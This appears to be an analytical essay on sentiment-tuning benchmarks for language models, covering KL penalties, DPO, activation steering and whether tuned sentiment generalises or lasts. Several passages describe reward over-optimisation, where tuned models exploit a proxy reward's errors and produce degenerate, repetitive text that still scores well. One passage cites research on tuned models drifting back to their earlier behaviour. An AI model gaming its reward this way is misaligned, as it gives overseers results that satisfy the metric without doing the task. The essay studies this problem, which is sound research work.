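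The reference model can also have faults. Pang and colleagues point out that models trained by imitation sometimes assign high probability to repetitive text, in which case staying close to them helps little. When they trained a translation model to raise the score of an automatic quality metric, long translations became more repetitive even with a strong KL penalty. In the metric's training data, only 58 of 247,157 translations had more than 40% repeated three-word sequences, and the metric scored such translations about as highly as those with little repetition (42.7 and 42.3).

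The KL penalty also doesn't ensure variety. In theory, if the reward is 1 for acceptable text and 0 for the rest, the best tuned model keeps the reference model's proportions among acceptable texts, but a real model may be unable to represent that ideal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with toy models that choose each token based only on the previous one. After training under the KL penalty with β at 0.02, 99.6% of their outputs were valid, but the outputs had become nearly identical. Another model of the same kind, fitted to match the ideal distribution as closely as possible, kept much more variety but produced valid text only 43% of the time.

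Larger models are better able to avoid this choice, but small differences in reward can still concentrate their output, as with the wedding and the picnic. According to *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generation, GX-Chen and colleagues proved the same year that under common settings the optimum itself puts most of its probability on a single high-reward region. Their result covers both the usual KL penalty and the version that measures divergence in the opposite direction.

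A "pessimistic" reward model is another defence, but the judge in the 2025 experiment rated only sentiment, so its scores would not have shown a loss of variety.

### How much training is too much?

The standard experiment on this question replaces human judges with a model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, defined the output of one large reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled pairs of answers to general instructions, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from up to 90,000 of these labels. The researchers then optimised a GPT-3 model against each proxy and watched the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed this formula, where d is the square root of the KL divergence:

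gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to its starting value at 25. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10. For reinforcement learning, the last d becomes ln d, so both the rise and the fall are more gradual. Larger proxies and more labels raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

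Random error alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects equally for quality and for noise, so half of any gain in the proxy score is real. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. A fall means that the proxy's errors are more systematic at high scores, like those of the classifier that accepted grids ending in 7.

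Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning worked much like stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. If the same holds in a sentiment test, a better reward-KL frontier on the training classifier may bring no improvement for a reader.

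DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimises too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used seven values of β and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as divergence grew. Runs with a weak constraint did best after only a quarter of the training data. IPO was the least affected. The smallest model, with a billion parameters, deteriorated almost at once. GPT-2-large is even smaller, though its task of continuing a movie review is easier.

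Because of the early peak, early checkpoints could keep DPO on the frontier in the movie-review test even if a run got worse later. The frontier graph would not show a drop in readers' opinion of the text.

Newer work links the safe amount of drift to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

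gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise the limit and gives training more opportunity to exploit errors. With the 150,000 pairs of the DPO test, the threshold is 12.6 nats if p is 1 and 8.0 nats if p is 0.01. These figures are rough because the proof assumes normally distributed rewards, and a classifier's scores tend to bunch at the extremes.

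In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the best gain grew in line with the square root of ln M as the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, although plain ln M fitted nearly as well. Either way, the returns from extra labels diminish quickly. Aouad and colleagues selected among existing answers or reweighted them rather than training a model, and they did not test human preferences.

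### Recent runs with a sentiment reward

Over-optimised sentiment models still break down in familiar ways. *Manifold Percolation* (2025) describes tuning TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on IMDb reviews. Ordinary PPO earned more reward than a version with an extra penalty that kept the meaning of the text close to the reference model's. But the printed sample from ordinary PPO after 300 training steps breaks off mid-review and repeats "ARCHAR" to the end. The paper also mentions output that repeats "good".

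The sample shows that the text collapsed into gibberish, but not why it scored well. Before the gibberish, the review complains about Matt Damon's narration and the songs. The other version's sample is coherent but makes the same complaints, so it is no better an example of positive sentiment. The paper relies on a measure of how tightly the outputs cluster and gives no scores from an independent sentiment grader.

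*IDRF* (Gromadskii, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a language model that starts with a fully masked text and fills in many tokens at a time. When trained only to raise a review-sentiment reward, the model produced repetitive reviews that rarely ended. A penalty on KL divergence from the reference model prevented this. Generating text one token at a time, as with PPO, is therefore not the cause.

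Milder damage is easier to overlook. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a four-billion-parameter story-writing model directly on a model's judgements of its stories raised its repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray symbols and non-English tokens began to appear in otherwise normal prose. In one story, a string of punctuation replaces the number of years a reporter had covered small-town oddities. A different training scheme, which compares stories in pairs and changes the criteria as training proceeds, lowered the repetition score to 7.52. The reward was for story quality, but a sentiment classifier would be even less likely to penalise a few stray symbols in a cheerful story.

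### If the classifier is the true reward

Researchers who use the movie-review test to compare training methods can reasonably reply that they defined the classifier's score as the goal, so a model that finds an odd way to raise it has succeeded. An optimiser that failed to find the highest-scoring text would be worse, whatever a reader thought of the result. Gao and colleagues made the same choice when they defined their gold model as the truth.

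The reply is sound for questions about optimisation, and researchers can even use the test to study one kind of over-optimisation. When PPO trains on a reward model that learned from SiEBERT's labels, SiEBERT serves as the gold model, so the test will show if the learned reward rises while SiEBERT's score falls. But when SiEBERT is itself the reward, the test cannot show whether its score has diverged from a reader's judgement.

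This limits what we can conclude from a higher score. For example, Zhang and colleagues added a controller to a DPO-tuned model and raised its score from 0.860 to as much as 0.963. The divergences were low, so the text may well be more positive, but the score alone doesn't show whether some of the gain came from phrases the classifier overrates.

It can also affect which method wins. In the example with the meaningless phrase, a method that wrote only ordinary praise would score 3.0 however far it drifted. At a KL of 7.2 nats, it would lose to the method that writes the phrase 82% of the time and scores 7.1, so the second method would appear more efficient on the reward-KL frontier.

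## What does control over sentiment show about steering models in general?

A rise in a model's sentiment score can be used to support four claims. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each needs beyond the score.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model scores higher on these prefixes | Prefixes that training did not use, and repeated training runs |
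| Readers find its text more positive | People who compare text from both models without knowing which wrote it |
| The tuning method works for other goals | The same method and the same rivals on other tasks and models |
| The model has acquired a lasting disposition | Other kinds of text, contrary instructions, and further training |

Most published tests establish the first claim. Human evaluations of small, old models in 2019 and 2022 give the second some direct support, but the 2026 movie-review experiments use SiEBERT as the grader instead of people. If drift is small and the classifier judges reviews well, the second claim probably follows from the first. About 400 human comparisons would test it to within five percentage points. The last two claims go well beyond what the score measures.

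### Why sentiment may be an easy case

Sentiment often shows in single words. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a language model read people's survey comments and predicted the ratings they had given. Its prediction was within one point of the person's rating for 86% of comments whose only sentiment words were positive, 58% of comments with no sentiment words, and 44% of comments whose only sentiment words were negative. Plain praise is therefore the easiest kind of sentiment to recognise, and it is what models have to write in the movie-review test.

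Sentiment doesn't always depend on particular words. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) class it with toxicity and politeness as a property of the whole text. They point out that "he's got some attitude!" is snarky although no single word makes it so. This makes grading harder, because a grader has to judge whatever text it receives. A model trained to score well can avoid the difficulty by using words whose sentiment is obvious.

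Ahmed and colleagues' method drafts a rough ending for each likely next token, uses a classifier to estimate how likely similar endings are to have the requested property, and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. Over 95% of the resulting texts had the requested property. Because the classifier defines that property, this result shows how well the method optimises the classifier's score.

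Sentiment may also have an unusually simple form inside the model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which it updates at every layer. A *direction* is a fixed pattern of change in those numbers. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. It compared the activations for positive and negative adjectives in template sentences such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it". Five ways of calculating the direction gave similar results, with cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A random direction scored at most 0.02.

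To test whether a Pythia model uses this direction, Tigges and colleagues gave it a phrase and replaced only the activations' value along the direction with the value from a phrase of the opposite sentiment. With the best direction, this reversed the model's classification of all the template sentences and 53.5% of phrases from real movie reviews. A random direction reversed it for 0.6% of the review phrases. The best direction came from a procedure that searches for the largest effect on the output. Subtracting the average negative activations from the average positive ones gave a direction that reversed the classification of only 17.4% of the review phrases.

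They also steered GPT-2 small as it continued an enthusiastic review. The more they pushed the activations in the negative direction, the more negative the continuation became, without becoming entirely incoherent. They give examples of this but no scores from a grader.

These results help explain why deleting the 2017 "sentiment neuron" did so little damage. A direction combines many units, so no single unit has to be essential.

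Newer work finds that a single direction describes the average difference between positive and negative texts better than it describes the difference within individual pairs. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write positive and negative accounts of 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a booking, in four tones and for four audiences. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, they subtracted the activations for each negative text from those for its positive partner. The average difference pointed almost the same way for new events as for those used to find the direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. But the shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

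Both findings can be true because the differences between individual texts cancel out in the average. Some of these differences are systematic and reflect tone and audience. When Du and colleagues steered Llama along the part related to tone, judges preferred the steered text for the requested tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of the texts kept the requested sentiment. A movie-review test measures average sentiment, so a method can do well on it by using only the shared direction.

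In GPT-2-large, little seems to counteract positive sentiment. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on sentiment of switching off each of 160 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. On average, 52 heads reliably raised the sentiment score and none reliably lowered it. When they did the same with 128 heads in a model that summarises Reddit posts, three reliably pushed the model towards the better summary and four towards the worse one.

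### Steering through activations

If sentiment is so accessible, controlling it may not require changing a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues left GPT-2-large's weights unchanged and trained a 256-parameter controller that adds a vector to the output of each of four attention heads. It matched the SiEBERT score of a DPO-tuned model with slightly less drift (about 0.0166 nats per token, compared with 0.0183). The DPO model was a public one with its own training data, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better. A sentiment classifier also guided the choice of heads, so SiEBERT was probably not an independent grader.

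Xizhe Zhang's *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard by testing separately whether steering reaches its target, can be reversed, responds smoothly to changes in strength, and leaves other behaviour unchanged. The sentiment experiment uses GPT-2 small and template sentences. It measures how strongly the model favours positive words over negative ones as the next word, so it doesn't show how a whole continuation would read.

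Steering with fixed directions, averaged over training sentences, produced about 94% of the requested shift on average, but it missed the targets for individual sentences by too much in all eight repetitions. Suppose, for example, that eight sentences should each shift by 2 points, but four shift by 3.8 and four don't move. The average shift is 1.9 points, or 95% of the target, but every sentence misses its target by at least 1.8 points.

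The fixed directions also failed the reversal test in all eight repetitions. Directions calculated from the test sentences did much better, and with them two of the three ways of choosing sites met the targets every time. But calculating these directions requires a positive and a negative version of each sentence in advance, and these aren't available when generating new text.

As a side effect, steering also shifted the model's next-token probabilities on 32 unrelated exam questions. The average shift was 0.006 to 0.012 nats, above the paper's limit of 0.001 in every repetition. The limit is strict, since the DPO-tuned model above shifted more than this on its own reviews. But a test that used only movie reviews would not have detected the change.

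*AxBench* (2025) extends steering tests from one property to many concepts. Its examples come from a language model prompted to work a given concept into a response "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". In its best-known result, simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations into many features. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). When they used labelled examples to choose the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's LoRA reference, which trains a small set of extra weights.

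This dispute is largely about finding the right feature, which is easy for sentiment. Tigges and colleagues found a usable direction from 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives. For a less obvious concept, finding the feature may be the hardest part of steering, and a sentiment test is weak evidence of how well a method can do that.

### Goals that depend on facts and context

SiEBERT can grade the sentiment of a review from its text alone, but grading a factual answer requires knowing the question, the facts, and sometimes which source the model was supposed to use.

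Zhang and colleagues also tested their controller on such a task. The model reads a passage containing altered facts and should answer from the passage, even if it has learned otherwise. One passage names Tim Story as the director of the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*. The untuned model replied that Tim Burton, not Story, directed it. This is true, but it counts as a failure on the task because it contradicts the passage. A scorer that only looks for the expected name counts it as a success, because the reply mentions Story.

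Versions of a controller are also hard to compare when answers must take a particular form, because whether they look equally good can depend on the measure. With one version, 81.9% of a Llama model's answers contained the expected name or phrase, but none consisted of it alone. The model would write "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist" where the expected answer was only "Jane Conrad". Another version, which acted only while the model was processing the prompt, scored 82.5% on the first measure and 64.7% on the second.

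The ranking of methods changed with the task as well. BiPO and LoReFT are rival methods that also work through activations.

| Method | Sentiment (GPT-2-large) | Answer contains the expected phrase (Qwen2-7B) | Answer is only that phrase (Qwen2-7B) | Summary preferred to a human-written one (GPT-J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | baseline | 39.3% | 0.2% | 44.4% |
| DPO | 0.86 | 79.3% | 3.9% | 62.1% |
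| Zhang and colleagues' controller | matches DPO | 83.0% | 16.3% | 61.7% |
| BiPO | never reaches DPO's score | 84.9% | 75.2% | 51.9% |
| LoReFT | never reaches DPO's score | 89.9% | 77.3% | 47.1% |

Anyone who chose a method by its sentiment score would have rejected the two that did best on factual answers. But each task used a different model, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the model.

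In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the model the same, Qwen2.5-14B, and compared several ways of choosing which attention heads to control. Three of these chose heads at random, though the vectors to add were still learned in training. Their main method, which switches heads off to see which ones matter, did best on factual answers (83.5%, compared with 74.9% for the best random selection) and on summaries (56.1%, compared with 48.6%). On sentiment, it was weaker than two other selection methods and one of the random selections, which produced a large change.

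Selecting heads carefully therefore mattered less for sentiment than for the other two goals. Zhang and colleagues don't assume that their ranking on GPT-2-large also holds for Qwen, and these results suggest that it doesn't.

### Larger models and other settings

Rankings of training algorithms can also change with a model's size. Li (2026, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*) trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad.

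| Method | Accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | Accuracy, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO goes from last place to first, and imitation goes from first to last. But much of the reversal comes from the table counting only answers in the required format. According to Li's figures for more lenient answer extraction, in the larger model SimPO falls to about 80.9% and imitation rises to about 80.3%, nearly closing the 9.4-point gap. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could also be chance, since there were only 1,319 test problems and a software bug had removed the variation between repeated runs.

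Li also compared 20 versions of DPO on the smaller model, with five runs each, and none did significantly better than the original. One averaged 4.1 points higher but fell short of the strict significance threshold needed for so many comparisons, so the experiment could have missed moderate improvements. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a variant with a slightly better reward-KL frontier on movie reviews will be noticeably better elsewhere.

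Settings may matter more than the choice of variant. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) estimates that a model trained with the best DPO settings would beat one trained with the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. DPO beat the model it started from in 73.3%. The best settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference datasets, and the ranking of settings could change sharply even between neighbouring model sizes. A learning rate and β chosen on GPT-2-large may therefore work poorly for a current model, and a comparison that reuses them could favour the wrong method.

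### What a simple test is good for

An easy task is useful for comparing algorithms because researchers know the reward exactly and it is practical to repeat each run. A failure on such a task can be more informative than a success. If a loss function makes GPT-2 collapse at some values of β when the model only has to write praise, its users have good reason to check for the same problem on other tasks. But poor results on sentiment don't always carry over to harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues' method for choosing heads did poorly on sentiment in Qwen2.5-14B but did best on the two harder tasks.

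Sentiment is also no longer the only task that has a known reward and needs little compute. The roughly 240 training runs in Li's study took about 235 hours of graphics-processor time in total, or about an hour each. Whether a mathematical answer is correct doesn't depend on a classifier's score, although the scoring can still reward format. However, a mathematics test requires a more capable model than GPT-2, and it has nothing like the smooth range from mild to strong praise that makes the movie-review frontier easy to draw.

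### Does the change last?

Zhang and colleagues' controller shows that a high sentiment score doesn't imply a lasting change to the model. With the controller on, the model generates praise for films about as reliably as one tuned with DPO. With the controller off, the model is exactly what it was before. A test that measures only the continuations can't distinguish a model with the controller on from one tuned with DPO.

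Changing the weights makes the effect more lasting, but further training can undo it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that tuned models tend to return to their earlier behaviour when trained again, a tendency they call elasticity. Performance on the tuned behaviour fell quickly at first, then more slowly as the model approached its original state. Elasticity was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data.

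Their theoretical explanation treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Predicting a text well and compressing it well are equivalent, because likely tokens need shorter codes. A model of limited size that compresses several datasets prioritizes the largest. When a small new dataset is added, the theorem predicts that performance on each older dataset changes at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the preference data, the tuned behaviour should change roughly 1,000 times as fast as the pretrained behaviour. The proof assumes that the model learns all the datasets jointly and that their contents follow a particular statistical distribution, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken literally.

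Another reason sentiment tuning is probably easy to reverse is that the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, so the tuned model may keep nearly all of its ability to write complaints. To test for a lasting disposition, researchers could continue training on ordinary reviews and count how many examples it takes for criticism to return.

To show that a model has acquired a cheerful disposition, tests would also need to cover subjects other than films. Such a model should be more positive about trains and neighbours too. Training on film reviews may instead make a model write about films more often, as it did with the "expert" in DExperts.

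### Chat models that already praise everything

Many chat models rarely write negative reviews, although the standard test assumes that they sometimes do. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, collected ten human reviews of each of 742 books from Goodreads and had several models write up to ten reviews of each. A classifier labelled every review positive or negative. The table shows the share of books whose reviews were all positive (an average above 0.95, with at most ten reviews per book).

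| Source of reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2, before chat training | 5.9% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 trained to imitate chat answers | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, also trained on human preferences | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

These percentages exaggerate the differences in how often individual reviews are positive, because one negative review removes a book from the count. If every review from a given source had the same independent chance of being positive, the percentages would correspond to about 70% positive reviews for humans, 75% for Llama 2 and 98% for Llama 2 Chat.

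The classifier was DistilBERT SST-2, which labels only 80.6% of IMDb reviews correctly. If it made errors at that rate here, a book with ten favourable human reviews would have only a 12% chance of receiving ten positive labels. The human figure is therefore probably too low. But classifier error can't explain the differences between the models, and the three Llama-based models start from the same pretrained network. Wu and colleagues suspect that preference training causes the differences, since people tend to prefer positive text.

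Asking Llama 2 Chat to write as a particular person reduced its figure from 82.1% to 58.1%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed above 97% with the same kind of prompt.

All of these models are from 2023 and early 2024. More recently, *PRAIB* (2026) compared language models with human reviewers of scientific papers, who mostly give middling scores on a ten-point scale. The models gave fewer of these and more sevens and eights. A model fine-tuned on real reviews came closest to the human pattern, so specialised training can reduce the bias.

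The standard test barely separates good methods from mediocre ones on a model like Llama 2 Chat. If 98% of the model's reviews are already positive, an ideal method could reach 100% with a drift of only 0.02 nats. Asking for negative reviews would be more demanding, because a model that writes them only 2% of the time has to drift by at least 3.9 nats to write them every time. Researchers can also keep using models without chat training, as most of them do.

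A user can tell a chat model which sentiment to write. Lorandi and Belz, for example, used a one-sentence prompt asking for a text with a given opening and sentiment. A tuning method for a chat model therefore has to outperform prompting as well as the untuned model.

### Asking for a proportion or a degree

Some targets are hard to reach with a prompt, such as a set of practice texts that is one-third positive, one-third neutral and one-third negative. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with texts about 39 occupations, using 100 responses for each. Its error measure is the average difference between the actual and requested shares. A model that always wrote positive text would have errors of 67, 33 and 33 percentage points, or 0.444 on average. Even a process that picked each sentiment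 with exactly the requested probability would score about 0.04, because 100 responses is a small sample.

| Model | Untuned | Told the proportions | Imitation | DPO | Jiang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.444 | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.114 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.099 | 0.270 | 0.075 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.159 | 0.435 | 0.236 | 0.394 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.269 | 0.341 | 0.231 | 0.314 | 0.182 |

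Telling a model the proportions increased the error every time. In three of the four models, the error was at or near 0.444, so almost every response had the same sentiment. The model writes each response without access to the others, so it can't adjust the sentiment of one to balance the rest. To match the proportions, it would have to choose a sentiment at random each time, with the right odds.

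In theory, training with DPO on these preference pairs does nothing to correct an existing bias. Each sentiment is preferred as often as it is rejected, so the loss is lowest when the tuned model favours each sentiment exactly as much as the reference model does. As this predicts, three of the models ended up fairly close to their original error, but Llama-3.1-8B became much worse. Jiang and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to its tendency to settle on one kind of answer. Their results for gender support this explanation. When the target was an equal split, every DPO-tuned model wrote about only one gender.

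The paper's own method adds a special token for each sentiment. One part of the training teaches the model to give these tokens the requested probabilities, and another teaches it to write text that matches the token. To generate a response, the program draws a token according to those probabilities and the model continues from it. This method gave the lowest error in three of the models, but Llama-3.1-8B did better without the tuning.

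The comparison omits an obvious baseline, in which a program picks a sentiment at random and asks for it in the prompt. This method needs no training, and if the model followed such requests reliably, its error would be close to 0.04.

Longer texts were harder to control. When the models wrote stories about a working day and a larger language model graded them, the method's errors on sentiment ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. The method still had the lowest sentiment error for each model, although for Qwen2.5-7B its error was only 0.01 lower than that from stating the proportions. It did no better than the alternatives on gender.

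Jiang and colleagues ran models trained on one of the gender targets through four general benchmarks and concluded that the side effects were negligible. Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score fell from 67.6 to 65.2. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was about 27% both before and after training. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so MMLU could hardly have revealed any damage.

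Controlling the degree of sentiment poses a different difficulty because the model needs examples across the whole range. The stories and reviews that Masoudian and colleagues used to train SENSESHIFT contain few strongly emotional sentences, and strongly negative ones are the rarest. The more positive the surrounding sentences were, the more edits their system needed to reverse a sentence's sentiment. They lacked the resources to test the largest open models and acknowledge that stronger models might narrow SENSESHIFT's lead.
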